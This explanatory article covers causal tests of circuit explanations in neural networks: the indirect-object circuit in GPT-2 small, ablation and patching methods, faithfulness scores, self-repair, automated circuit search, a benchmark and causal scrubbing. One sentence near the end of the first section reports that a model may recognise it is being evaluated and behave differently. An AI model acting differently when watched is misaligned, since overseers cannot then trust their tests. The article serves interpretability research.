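# Causal tests of circuit explanations, and whether they can show that an AI model is understood

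## What is a circuit explanation, and what does it claim?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computation produces its behaviour. One of its main products is the circuit explanation, which consists of a circuit (a subset of the network's components and connections) and an account of what each part computes. Together these should explain a particular behaviour, meaning what the network does on a stated set of inputs, judged by a stated measure.

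The best-known example concerns GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that is tiny by current standards. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) investigated which parts of the model produce that answer, and how. They called the task indirect object identification (IOI) because the missing word is the indirect object of "gave". Other researchers have been retesting their circuit since then.

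Researchers had to search for the circuit because no person chose GPT-2 small's weights, the roughly 124 million numbers that training adjusts. The weights are all public, and anyone can record every value the model computes on the way to "Mary". But developers specify how a model learns and not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) draws the same contrast. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students come to understand those lines well. They can also inspect anything they like inside the trained network, but nobody has a compact description of how it works.

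### Inside a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. The vector at each token position is called the residual stream, and the model's twelve layers update it in turn. Each layer takes the residual stream as input and adds its output to it.

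Each layer computes with twelve attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with a key from that position and from every earlier one. The better the match, the larger the attention weight. The head then combines information from all those positions in proportion to the weights and adds the result to the current position's stream. So "the head attends to Mary" means that it gives a large weight to the position of "Mary". The MLP works on each position separately. It passes the position's vector through simple units called neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it.

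After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so worse predictions have a higher loss. On IOI sentences, GPT-2 small gives the right name a probability of 49 percent on average, and a 49 percent prediction has a loss of about 0.71. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

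Since every component adds its output to the same stream, the vector at the end is a plain sum (leaving aside some rescaling steps):

h₁₂ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + … + (Attn₁₂ + MLP₁₂)

Here h₀ is the vector the token started with, and Attn and MLP are the outputs of each layer's heads and neurons. Researchers can use this equation to work out how much a single head contributed directly to the score for "Mary". But each head's output depends on what earlier components wrote, so a head can be vital to the answer without contributing to it directly. A circuit therefore has to include the connections between components as well as the components themselves.

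### One sentence through GPT-2 small

A simple procedure solves the puzzle: find the names, drop any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out this procedure. They found the heads by working backwards from the logits. They replaced a head's activation (an internal value the network computes while processing an input) with its activation from a matching sentence about three unrelated people. They then measured the change in the logit difference, which is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John".

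The model must first record that "John" has appeared before. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and record its position. The model also gets this information by a less direct route. Previous-token heads copy a trace of the first "John" onto the next word, "went", and induction heads at the second "John" then match that trace and attend to "went". Researchers already knew that induction heads continue repeated sequences, so it was a surprise to find them serving as pointers to an earlier name here.

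Four heads at the last word, "to", attend to the second "John" and read this record. Wang and colleagues named them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence. Their output goes into the queries of a later group, the name-mover heads, and makes them attend less to John.

The three name movers attend to names and copy whatever they attend to. With John suppressed, most of their attention goes to "Mary" (the average weight on the right name is 0.59), which raises the score for "Mary". To check that these heads copy names, Wang and colleagues computed what each one would output if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

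The circuit also includes two less expected heads, called negative name movers. Unlike the name movers, they lower the score of the name they attend to. This may reduce confident mistakes, though that is speculation. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads, which normally contribute little, took over. The circuit includes eight of these backup name movers. It is unclear why the model has them, but one guess is that training with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, led the model to develop spares.

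### Information that is present and information that is used

The researchers needed interventions to test whether the model uses information about the repeated name. Watching for activations that track the name could only have shown that the information is there. A successful probe, a small classifier that people often train to read a property off a model's activations, has the same limitation.

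In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The main verbs in the training examples were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes could still tell past from present in the resulting models about 80 percent of the time, where guessing would get 50. They did about as well on models whose training data had mixed tenses. Much of the information about tense came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started from, and it remained there unused.

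More recent work makes the point by pushing on what the probe finds. In *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), the probe that best fitted the activations of Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, turned out to be useless as a lever. Shifting the activations along its direction left the error in the model's output at 13.7, exactly where it stood with no intervention. A probe that fitted less closely, because of a penalty on large weights, brought the error down to 7.1. Overfitting accounts for some of this, since the first probe did much worse on fresh Llama data. But in the paper's other testbed, built on a simple statistical process, the best reader stayed the best on fresh data and still moved nothing. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar split: many of the features that a probe relies on have little influence on whether the model answers true or false. (A feature is a direction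 or unit in the activations that researchers take to stand for one concept.)

The IOI work provides evidence that a probe cannot. Wang and colleagues asked whether the S-inhibition heads pass along the identity of the repeated name or the place where it first appeared. They ran altered sentences through the model, took these heads' outputs and inserted them into the original run. Inverting only the information about place moved the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so that the model now favoured "John". Inverting only the identity lowered it to 1.77, and inverting both gave −3.16, close to a mirror image of normal behaviour. The model therefore uses both kinds of information but relies mainly on place. A probe might well have found both without showing whether the model uses them or which matters more.

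### Convincing explanations and true ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can be plausible without being at all faithful, which is dangerous when people rely on it. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

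People also can't check an explanation's faithfulness by judging whether it sounds right. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that if people knew how the model worked, they wouldn't need the explanation.

Saliency maps are heat maps meant to mark the parts of a picture that drove an image-recognition network's decision. They tend to highlight plausible features, such as a cat's ears. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Morcos and Leavitt (2020) recount what happened when other researchers reset all of a network's weights to random values. Many methods for making saliency maps still produced nearly the same maps. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter with no connection to the network. People had been mistaking the outlines of objects for the reasons behind the network's decisions.

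Evidence for the three-step account of IOI has to come from interventions. The account is about as plausible as an explanation can be, since it is how a person might solve the puzzle, but its plausibility should not count as evidence that the model works this way.

Researchers also use "faithfulness" to mean a score. A circuit's faithfulness score measures how closely its output matches the full model's when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, which means replacing those activations with ones that carry no information about the current input. A high score is evidence that an explanation is faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but it is weaker evidence than the shared name suggests, because the score measures only the circuit's output and the explanation also makes claims about what happens inside the circuit.

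### Four claims of rising strength

Someone who presents the IOI circuit could be claiming any of these:

1. These heads matter to the answer.
2. These heads suffice to produce the answer.
3. These heads compute the answer by finding the names, dropping the repeated one and outputting the other.
4. Researchers understand GPT-2 small.

Disabling a component and checking whether the answer changes can understate how much the component matters, because other components may compensate for its loss. The name movers are the heads that normally supply the answer, but disabling them reduces the logit difference by only 5 percent because the backup heads compensate. From that result alone, someone would conclude that the name movers hardly matter.

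Testing sufficiency requires the opposite experiment, keeping the circuit and ablating the other heads. When Wang and colleagues did this, the circuit retained 87 percent of the full model's logit difference. However, they left all the MLPs running, and the model can't do the task with every MLP after the first layer knocked out, so they showed only that these heads suffice with the MLPs' help. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists inferring necessity from sufficiency among the field's common errors, because a second pathway may produce the same behaviour. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that runs two identical circuits side by side, either of which can produce the answer, so that a researcher who found only one would get a perfect score but miss half the mechanism.

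The swapped signals are good evidence for the algorithm, and Wang and colleagues also used it to predict a failure. If the model works by detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John's second appearance, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4 percent. The prediction succeeded, though they concede that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit. The result also counts against the three-step account. Taken literally, the procedure would drop both names and have nothing left to output, yet the model still ranked the right name higher about 77 percent of the time, so something outside the three steps must be contributing.

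The claim to understand the model is much stronger. The IOI sentences come from 15 templates and cover a tiny part of what GPT-2 small can do, and the explanation has gaps even there. Wang and colleagues say that they don't understand what the MLPs contribute, or why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that the circuit agrees with the model on more than 97 percent of the prompts that the model gets right but only about 15 percent of those it gets wrong, so at best the circuit explains why the model succeeds.

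In practice, researchers often don't keep the four claims separate. *Position* (2026), an audit of the field's causal language, describes how researchers repeatedly report a good test score as support for a claim about mechanism without stating the assumptions needed to infer the mechanism from the score.

This question matters outside the field because some people propose that if developers halt frontier training (the training of the most capable models), they should resume only once they can show that they understand the models they already have. Such a rule needs a measure of understanding, and a score that supports "these heads suffice" doesn't provide one. Behavioural tests alone aren't enough either, because a model may recognise that it is being evaluated and act differently, as Barez and colleagues note. They also caution that many researchers assume that understanding how a model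 works makes it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested.

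## How do ablation and activation patching test a circuit?

In both ablation and activation patching, researchers change some of a model's activations partway through a run and compare the output with that of an unmodified run. The replacement values they choose determine which claim they are testing.

### Choosing a replacement

The simplest choice is zero ablation, which sets a component's output to zeros to test whether the model needs that output. But part of a head's output is often the same on every input, and later components may rely on that constant part. Zeroing the head removes the constant part along with the information that varies with the input. Wang and colleagues suspected that this was why zero ablation gave them noisy results on IOI.

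Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. The average keeps whatever is constant across the set and removes whatever varies, so the ablation tests whether the model needs the varying part. The result therefore depends on the reference set. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would still carry the information that a name is repeated, which the circuit is supposed to detect. To remove that information, they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. They computed a separate average for each sentence template to keep the grammatical information intact.

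Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation on another, randomly chosen input. This tests whether the component's information about the original input matters. The advantage of this method is that the component does produce such values, whereas it may never produce its own average activation. But the new value also carries false information, which can cause a separate kind of damage. For example, a name mover may start raising the score for "Susan" as well as stop raising it for "Mary".

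Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two kinds of damage deletion and spoofing. Spoofing can make the model treat the input as a different one, or it can create a contradictory mixture that the model never met in training. Someone who wants to know how much a component matters is asking about deletion only, so Li and Janson look for the replacement that does the least damage while carrying no information about the input. They call it optimal ablation, and it uses a single constant:

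a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M(X with the component set to a), M(X) ) ]

Here X is an input from the task, M is the model, E is the average over inputs, and L measures how far the altered output is from the original. No other uninformative replacement can give a lower average loss than a*, because the expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from many constants, and an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it. So if another method gives a higher average loss than a*, the excess must be spoofing.

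The excess is large on IOI in GPT-2 small. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 percent as much as resample ablation and 33 percent as much as mean ablation. Li and Janson also use the hand-made IOI circuit to support optimal ablation. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size that their search found had only 29 percent less error than the hand-made one. Under the other methods, searches found smaller circuits with 84 to 85 percent less error, which would make the hand-made circuit look poor. This second argument is weaker because it assumes that the hand-made circuit is good, which the tests are supposed to establish. A practical drawback of optimal ablation is that researchers have to find the constants by training, and the best constants change with the circuit.

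These differences also affect whole circuits. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that a circuit's faithfulness score can change a great deal with the ablation method.

### Patching in two directions

Activation patching gives researchers more control, because they pick a second prompt that differs from the first in one respect. They run the model on the second prompt, save an activation, and insert it into the run on the first. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". If the second prompt is "The Louvre is in", the patch tests for information about the landmark. If it is "Il Colosseo è dentro", the patch tests for information about the language. Patching doesn't detect components that work the same way on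 both prompts. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will miss whatever makes the model answer with a country, since both prompts call for one.

Researchers call the prompt that produces the behaviour clean and the other one corrupted. In noising, they patch a corrupted activation into a clean run and check whether the behaviour breaks. This finds activations that are necessary to maintain the behaviour. In denoising, they patch a clean activation into a corrupted run and check whether the behaviour comes back. This finds activations that are sufficient to restore it.

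These two methods can find different components. Heimersheim and Nanda show why with a circuit of three parts, where A and B feed into C and only C affects the output. A and B are both on in the clean run and both off in the corrupted one.

| | Noising: switch A off in the clean run | Denoising: switch A on in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C goes off, so the test finds A | C stays off because B is off, so the test misses A |
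| C = A OR B | C stays on because B is on, so the test misses A | C comes on, so the test finds A |

A and B are each necessary but not sufficient in the AND circuit, and sufficient but not necessary in the OR circuit. Someone who tested the OR circuit only by noising one component at a time would conclude that neither A nor B matters.

Denoising can also miss parts of a circuit. For example, a model might complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. First a head copies "Nobel" onto the position of "Peace", and then a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring only that neuron's clean value in a corrupted run brings back "Prize", even though the head is also part of the circuit, because the clean value already contains the result of the earlier computation in the clean run. Denoising therefore finds a cross-section of the circuit, a set of points through which all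 the needed information passes.

Real models seem to contain both kinds of gate. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used both noising and denoising to search GPT-2 small for IOI connections. They labelled a connection AND if they found it only by noising, OR if they found it only by denoising, and ADDER if they found it by both, meaning that the inputs add up. They then compared the result with the groups of heads that Wang and colleagues had described. The inputs to an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same job, as one would expect if those heads were interchangeable, while the inputs to an AND gate usually came from heads with different jobs. This is better evidence than their other finding, that removing one input of an OR gate does little harm, because their labelling method more or less guarantees that result.

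Both directions can also test a whole circuit. Researchers can noise everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour survives, or run the model on a corrupted prompt, restore the circuit's clean activations and see whether the behaviour returns. The second test is more lenient because, as Miller and colleagues point out, the restored activations can also reach the output through connections that the circuit leaves out.

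### Path patching

Patching a head changes the input of everything downstream, so it can't show which connections matter. Suppose head A affects the output and head B reads from A. B might pass A's signal on to the output, or A might write to the output directly while B only boosts or dampens the result. Patching A would give the same result in both cases.

Path patching separates them by changing A's output for only one chosen receiver. Wang and colleagues used it to trace the IOI circuit. They first patched the paths from each head to the logits, including those through MLPs but not those through other heads. Patching the name movers sharply lowered the logit difference, and patching the two negative name movers raised it. They then patched the paths from each earlier head to the name movers' queries and found the S-inhibition heads. Patching the paths from the S-inhibition heads to those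 queries made the name movers attend more to "John".

They then tested whether the S-inhibition heads get their information about the repeated name's position from two earlier groups of heads, the duplicate-token and induction heads. Altering only the position information in the earlier heads' output lowered the logit difference at least 88 percent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Swapping in a different name at the same position had less than 8 percent of that effect. These results give evidence of what information the connection carries, as well as evidence that it exists.

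In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues formalised path patching as a way to state and test claims about where a behaviour is located. Checking every complete path from input to output is usually impractical, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Most work on larger circuits patches single connections, called edges. Causal scrubbing does follow complete paths, and tests an explanation's claims about each one.

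### The faithfulness score

To turn such a test into a score, researchers compare three versions of the model: the full model, the circuit with everything else ablated, and an empty circuit in which they have ablated everything. If m is the mean logit difference, the score is

F = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty)

An empty circuit gets 0. A circuit that matches the full model's mean logit difference gets 1.

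Wang and colleagues reported a mean logit difference of 3.56 for the full model, and the IOI circuit fell short of that by 0.46, so its own difference was 3.10. If the empty circuit has no preference between the names, F = 3.10 / 3.56 = 0.87, which matches the 87 percent they published. If the empty circuit instead favoured the right name by 0.50, F would fall to (3.10 − 0.50) / (3.56 − 0.50) = 2.60 / 3.06 = 0.85, because it would no longer count the part of the logit difference that the model produces without the circuit.

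Now suppose we remove the negative name movers, the heads that lower the score of the right name, from the circuit, and its logit difference rises to 4.10. Then F = (4.10 − 0.50) / 3.06 = 1.18. The circuit does the task better than the model does, which makes it a worse account of the model. Zhang and colleagues got such scores in practice when they retested two automatically found IOI circuits under mean ablation, with one scoring 1.17 and the other 1.49.

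Errors of this kind can also cancel out. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a circuit with half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can appear to recover the full behaviour, and they call this an unsolved problem. Some researchers instead use KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It penalises departures in either direction, but it also picks up differences unrelated to the task.

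### Completeness and minimality

A circuit can have a good faithfulness score and still leave out half of the mechanism, as in the imaginary model with two identical circuits side by side. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. If the circuit C really contains everything that the model M uses for the task, the two should respond alike when researchers damage them in the same way. So for every set K of components in the circuit,

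|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. (In this formula and the next, F is their notation for the plain mean logit difference and not the scaled score.) In the imaginary model, let C be one of the twin circuits and let K be all of C. Removing K leaves C with nothing, while the model carries on with the other twin. The gap is large, and the missing half comes to light.

Nobody can try every K, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random sets, then whole groups of heads such as all the name movers, and both kinds gave small gaps. They then built sets by repeatedly adding the component that widened the gap most. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the full model's logit difference. The match with the 87 percent above is a coincidence. The sets with the largest gaps mixed heads from several groups and made no obvious sense. The IOI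 circuit is therefore incomplete by Wang and colleagues' own standard.

They also tested a smaller, naive circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit, so anyone judging by faithfulness alone would have chosen it. But tests that removed random sets of heads and whole groups of heads were enough to show that it was incomplete.

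Minimality is the opposite requirement, that the circuit contains nothing it could do without. Simply removing a component v and looking for a drop won't do, because a spare may cover for it. The test asks instead whether there is some set K, not containing v, such that once K is gone, removing v makes a difference:

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| should be large for some K

In the twin example, removing one twin would show a researcher that every part of the other matters. Every component of the IOI circuit passed, with an effect of at least 1 percent of the full logit difference. That is a low bar, especially since the researchers could choose, for each component, the K that gave it the largest effect.

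Other researchers test completeness by removing the whole circuit from the model and checking that the behaviour disappears. Chen and colleagues prefer this test because sampling a few sets K may miss the ones that matter. It also takes much less computation, though it can't show which part of an incomplete circuit is missing.

### Self-repair

These definitions are indirect because models can contain spare components, such as the backup name movers. When the rest of a model makes up for a lost component, researchers call it self-repair. Four of the eight backups behave much like name movers even when the name movers are intact. Others behave differently, for example by attending equally to both names.

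In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of compensation in models trained without dropout, where ablating one attention layer caused a later one to make up for it. So dropout, the suspected origin of the IOI backups, can't explain such compensation in general.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much later components compensate for an ablated head. They compared the head's direct effect, which is what it adds to the correct token's logit without going through later components, with the change in that logit when they ablated the head. If the direct effect is 0.5 and nothing compensates, the logit should fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, later components have supplied the other 0.3, and the ablation understates the head's direct effect by more than half.

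"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, on ordinary text as well as special tasks like IOI. The repair was rarely complete, and it varied too much from token to token for a standard correction to work. Sometimes the model did better with the head removed. Part of the repair, possibly 30 percent, came from LayerNorm, a step that divides the residual stream by a measure of its own size before the model computes the logits. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains, even if no other component reacts to the removal.

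Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one, and that the word "backup" is misleading. They say the components that seem to compensate oppose the main signal whenever it is present. When researchers remove the signal, this opposition stops too, so the components look as if they are compensating for the loss.

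An ordinary ablation can't distinguish between the two accounts, because it compares only two states, with the component and without it. Ahmad and colleagues turned the signal down gradually instead. They worked with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false, where one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. They write λ for the strength of the signal in those neurons: 1 is normal, 0 is neutral and −1 is the value for the opposite verdict. A backup that switches on when the signal is lost should do nothing new until λ falls below some level. A component that always opposes the signal should follow a straight line,

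contribution = own + γλ

with a negative slope γ. Here "own" is what the component contributes when the signal is neutral. Of 81 downstream components, 68 had a slope that clearly differed from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at strengths that the researchers had held back. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, all with negative slopes.

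This is good evidence against a sudden switch in the cases they tested. It may not apply elsewhere, because they chose components whose outputs relate to truth or falsehood, and the lines hold only within the signal's natural range. The lines also describe averages over many statements, so single tokens could still show the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, the compensating components are part of how the model normally works, and a circuit that leaves them out as spares is incomplete.

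### Searching for circuits automatically

Finding the IOI circuit by hand took a lot of work, so researchers have tried to automate the search. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which follows the same routine as a human researcher. It starts at the output and patches each incoming edge with a corrupted activation. If the result changes by less than a set threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. Otherwise, it keeps the edge and moves on to the edges that feed into it. ACDC must run the model at least once for each edge it tests, which is slow in a large model.

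Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids most of those runs by estimating the effect of each patch. It multiplies the difference between an edge's corrupted and clean activations by the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when the activation changes slightly:

estimated effect ≈ (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient

A few passes through the model give an estimate for every edge at once, and the circuit consists of the edges with the largest estimates. But the gradient is only reliable for tiny changes, and a patch can be a big one. EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients) averages the gradients at several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. This takes a few times more computation and usually gives better estimates.

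Edge Pruning searches for a circuit by training. It gives each edge a number between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the original activation, 0 replaces it, and values in between mix the original with the replacement. Training adjusts all the numbers together to bring as many as possible to 0 while keeping the output close to the full model's. Rounding each number to 0 or 1 then gives a circuit. Li and Janson built a related method, uniform gradient sampling, which found an IOI circuit of 385 edges. The smallest ACDC circuit with comparable error had about twice as many.

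Most of these searches use noising, so they have the same trouble with OR gates. Suppose the model needs only one of two edges, A and B. If ACDC tests A first, removing A changes nothing, so ACDC deletes it. B is then essential, so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC tests B first, it keeps A instead. EAP does worse and may drop both, because a small change to either edge has no effect while both are intact. Edge Pruning keeps one edge, and which one depends on the starting values of its optimization.

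Chen and colleagues tested this by repeating each search 30 times with different random seeds. Edge Pruning circuits of 5,000 edges for IOI varied a lot between repeats. When the search used noising and denoising together, the average difference between two circuits shrank by about 510 edges. Removing one of these circuits from the model also hurt task performance more, a sign that the circuit was more complete. Its faithfulness was about the same, so a search guided by faithfulness alone would not favor including the missing edges.

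The score can also mislead a search more directly. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that it sometimes ranked the worse of two equally large circuits higher.

### Comparing the methods

Researchers used to test each new search method on tasks and scores of their own choosing, which made it hard to tell whether the methods were improving. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods on the same tasks and scores. It covers IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark uses the same corrupted prompts for every method and keeps part of the test data private.

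A method can nearly always get a higher faithfulness score by including more of the model, so Mueller and colleagues have each method produce circuits at a range of sizes, from 0.1 percent of the edges up to the whole model, and plot F against size. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve. It is higher when circuits do the task well, even if they do it better than the model. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line F = 1. Any departure from the model increases it, so a perfect score is 0.

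They also trained a small model to solve IOI with a circuit that they had specified in advance. There they could check directly whether a method ranked the true edges above the others, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance. A selection of the results:

| Method | CMD: IOI, GPT-2 small | CMD: IOI, Llama | CMD: arithmetic, Llama | CMD: hard science questions, Llama | Ranking of known edges (higher is better) |
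|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Patching every edge | 0.02 | not run | not run | not run | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| EAP-IG (averaging over inputs) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

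EAP-IG did best on average over both measures. Methods that include or exclude whole components did poorly, since one component brings in many edges. The random circuits score about 0.75, which is what a method would get if its circuits did nothing until they contained more than half of the model. A score of 0.03 is impressive by comparison, but we can learn little from it about the smallest circuits. The area gives equal weight to each percentage point of size, so a method could get 0.03 even if its circuits with 1 percent of the edges recovered nothing.

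Patching every edge to measure its true effect, rather than estimating it, ranked first on IOI in GPT-2 small. On the same task in Qwen-2.5, a model with half a billion parameters, however, the method's CMD was 0.49. Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples, which may be part of the reason. They also point out that it measures each edge separately, and that separate effects may not predict what happens when many edges are removed at once.

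The results in the last column are harder to dismiss. EAP with mean ablation ranked the known edges better than EAP-IG did, even though its CMD on GPT-2 small was about ten times worse. Patching every edge had the best CMD on GPT-2 small but ranked the known edges worse than chance. The known edges belong to one small model that was trained to contain them, so it may not be typical. But it is the only model in the benchmark whose correct circuit is known, and a good CMD on other models didn't predict a good ranking of its edges.

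Later entries improved the scores further. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition where three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the results of several methods, including a version of Edge Pruning that started from EAP-IG's estimates. This raised the CPR for IOI in GPT-2 small from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43. Another team dropped edges that seemed to help on one sample of the data and hurt on another, and used a better way of choosing among the rest. This gave some of the lowest CMD scores, though on multiple-choice questions in Llama its CMD was 0.45, worse than EAP-IG's 0.14.

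A CPR of 2.43 means that, averaged over all sizes, the circuits favour the right answer more than twice as strongly as the model does, measured from the empty circuit. Such circuits can't also have a low CMD. EAP-IG got a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 for IOI in Gemma-2 2B. An average F of 3.20 would put the CMD at 2.20 or more, so the two scores must come from different sets of circuits. A high CPR may help in finding the parts that make a model good at a task, but CMD is the relevant score for explaining what the model does.

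MIB has a second track that tests what the parts of a circuit compute, which neither measure does. It uses interchange interventions. Suppose someone claims that certain directions in a model's activations hold the carried 1 in an addition. If the claim is right, copying the values along those directions from 30 + 47, which has no carry, into 17 + 25, which has one, should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The strongest method, distributed alignment search, learns the directions from examples of the target variable. In Llama, it found directions for the carried 1 that produced the predicted answer 65 percent of the time at the best layer. Features from sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting activations into readable concepts without such examples, did no better than the model's raw activations.

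## How does causal scrubbing test a whole explanation, and what did it find?

A circuit explanation makes claims about what each part of the circuit computes, but ablating everything outside the circuit doesn't test those claims. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation behind the IOI work, introduced a method that tests all of an explanation's claims at once and gives a single number as the result. The method uses the fact that any explanation implies that many of a model's activations are interchangeable. For example, if a head only records whether a name is a repeat, its output on one sentence with a repeated name should work just as well in another such sentence. In a single run, causal scrubbing makes every swap the explanation permits and measures how much worse the model's predictions become.

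The researchers wanted to test explanations automatically, much as programmers test software. Without automatic tests, only an expert who deeply understands both the explanation and the behaviour can judge an explanation, and there aren't enough such experts to check explanations of large models.

### Writing the explanation down

Researchers first have to turn an informal explanation into a formal hypothesis, which has three parts:

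- **G, a graph of the model.** Its nodes are computations and its edges show which computations feed into which. Researchers can redraw the model as they like, for instance by splitting a layer's output into one term per head, as long as the redrawn version gives the same result on every input in the dataset.
- **I, a graph of the interpretation.** It takes the same inputs, but its nodes compute simple features such as "this name is a repeat".
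- **c, a map from I to G.** It assigns each node of I to its own node in G. If one node feeds another in I, the matching nodes in G must be connected too.

Any node of G with no counterpart in I is unimportant according to the hypothesis. G usually includes the loss as its last step, so the behaviour to explain is the model's average loss on the dataset.

The map matches activations to features but doesn't specify how the activations encode them. Causal scrubbing therefore tests the claim that a node's activations on two inputs are interchangeable whenever the feature has the same value on both. This is slightly weaker than the claim that the activation represents the feature.

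### One run of the test

*Causal Scrubbing* illustrates the method with a model that takes three numbers and should answer "yes" if the first or second is greater than 3. Three activations, A, B and C, are computed from the numbers and feed into a fourth, D, which gives the answer. According to the hypothesis, A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second, and D computes whether either condition holds. The hypothesis also assumes that C and the third number don't affect the answer.

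In the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), the first number is greater than 3, so A's value on one input should work equally well in a run on the other. B's value shouldn't, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 isn't. D's values should be interchangeable, because each input meets at least one of the conditions. C's value can come from any input. And because A should depend only on the first number, we can give it the 5 from one input and the second and third numbers from another.

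The algorithm combines these swaps by working back from the output. At each node it draws a random input from all those that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, and then does the same for the nodes that feed into it. Here is one possible run on (5, 6, 7), with made-up draws:

| What the run needs | What the drawn input has to match | Input drawn |
|---|---|---|
| D | (5, 6, 7) on "is either of the first two greater than 3?" (yes) | (2, 9, 1) |
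| A | (2, 9, 1) on "is the first greater than 3?" (no) | (1, 7, 8) |
| B | (2, 9, 1) on "is the second greater than 3?" (yes) | (0, 4, 2) |
| C | nothing | (6, 1, 3) |
| The numbers A should ignore | nothing | (8, 0, 4) |
| The numbers B should ignore | nothing | (9, 3, 5) |

A therefore runs on (1, 0, 4), B on (9, 4, 5) and C on (6, 1, 3), so none of them runs on the original input, (5, 6, 7). D combines their results, and the researchers compare its answer with the right answer for the original input. If the hypothesis is correct, the model will still output "yes", because B received a 4. If, contrary to the hypothesis, A uses the third number or C affects the answer, some runs will give wrong answers and the average loss will rise.

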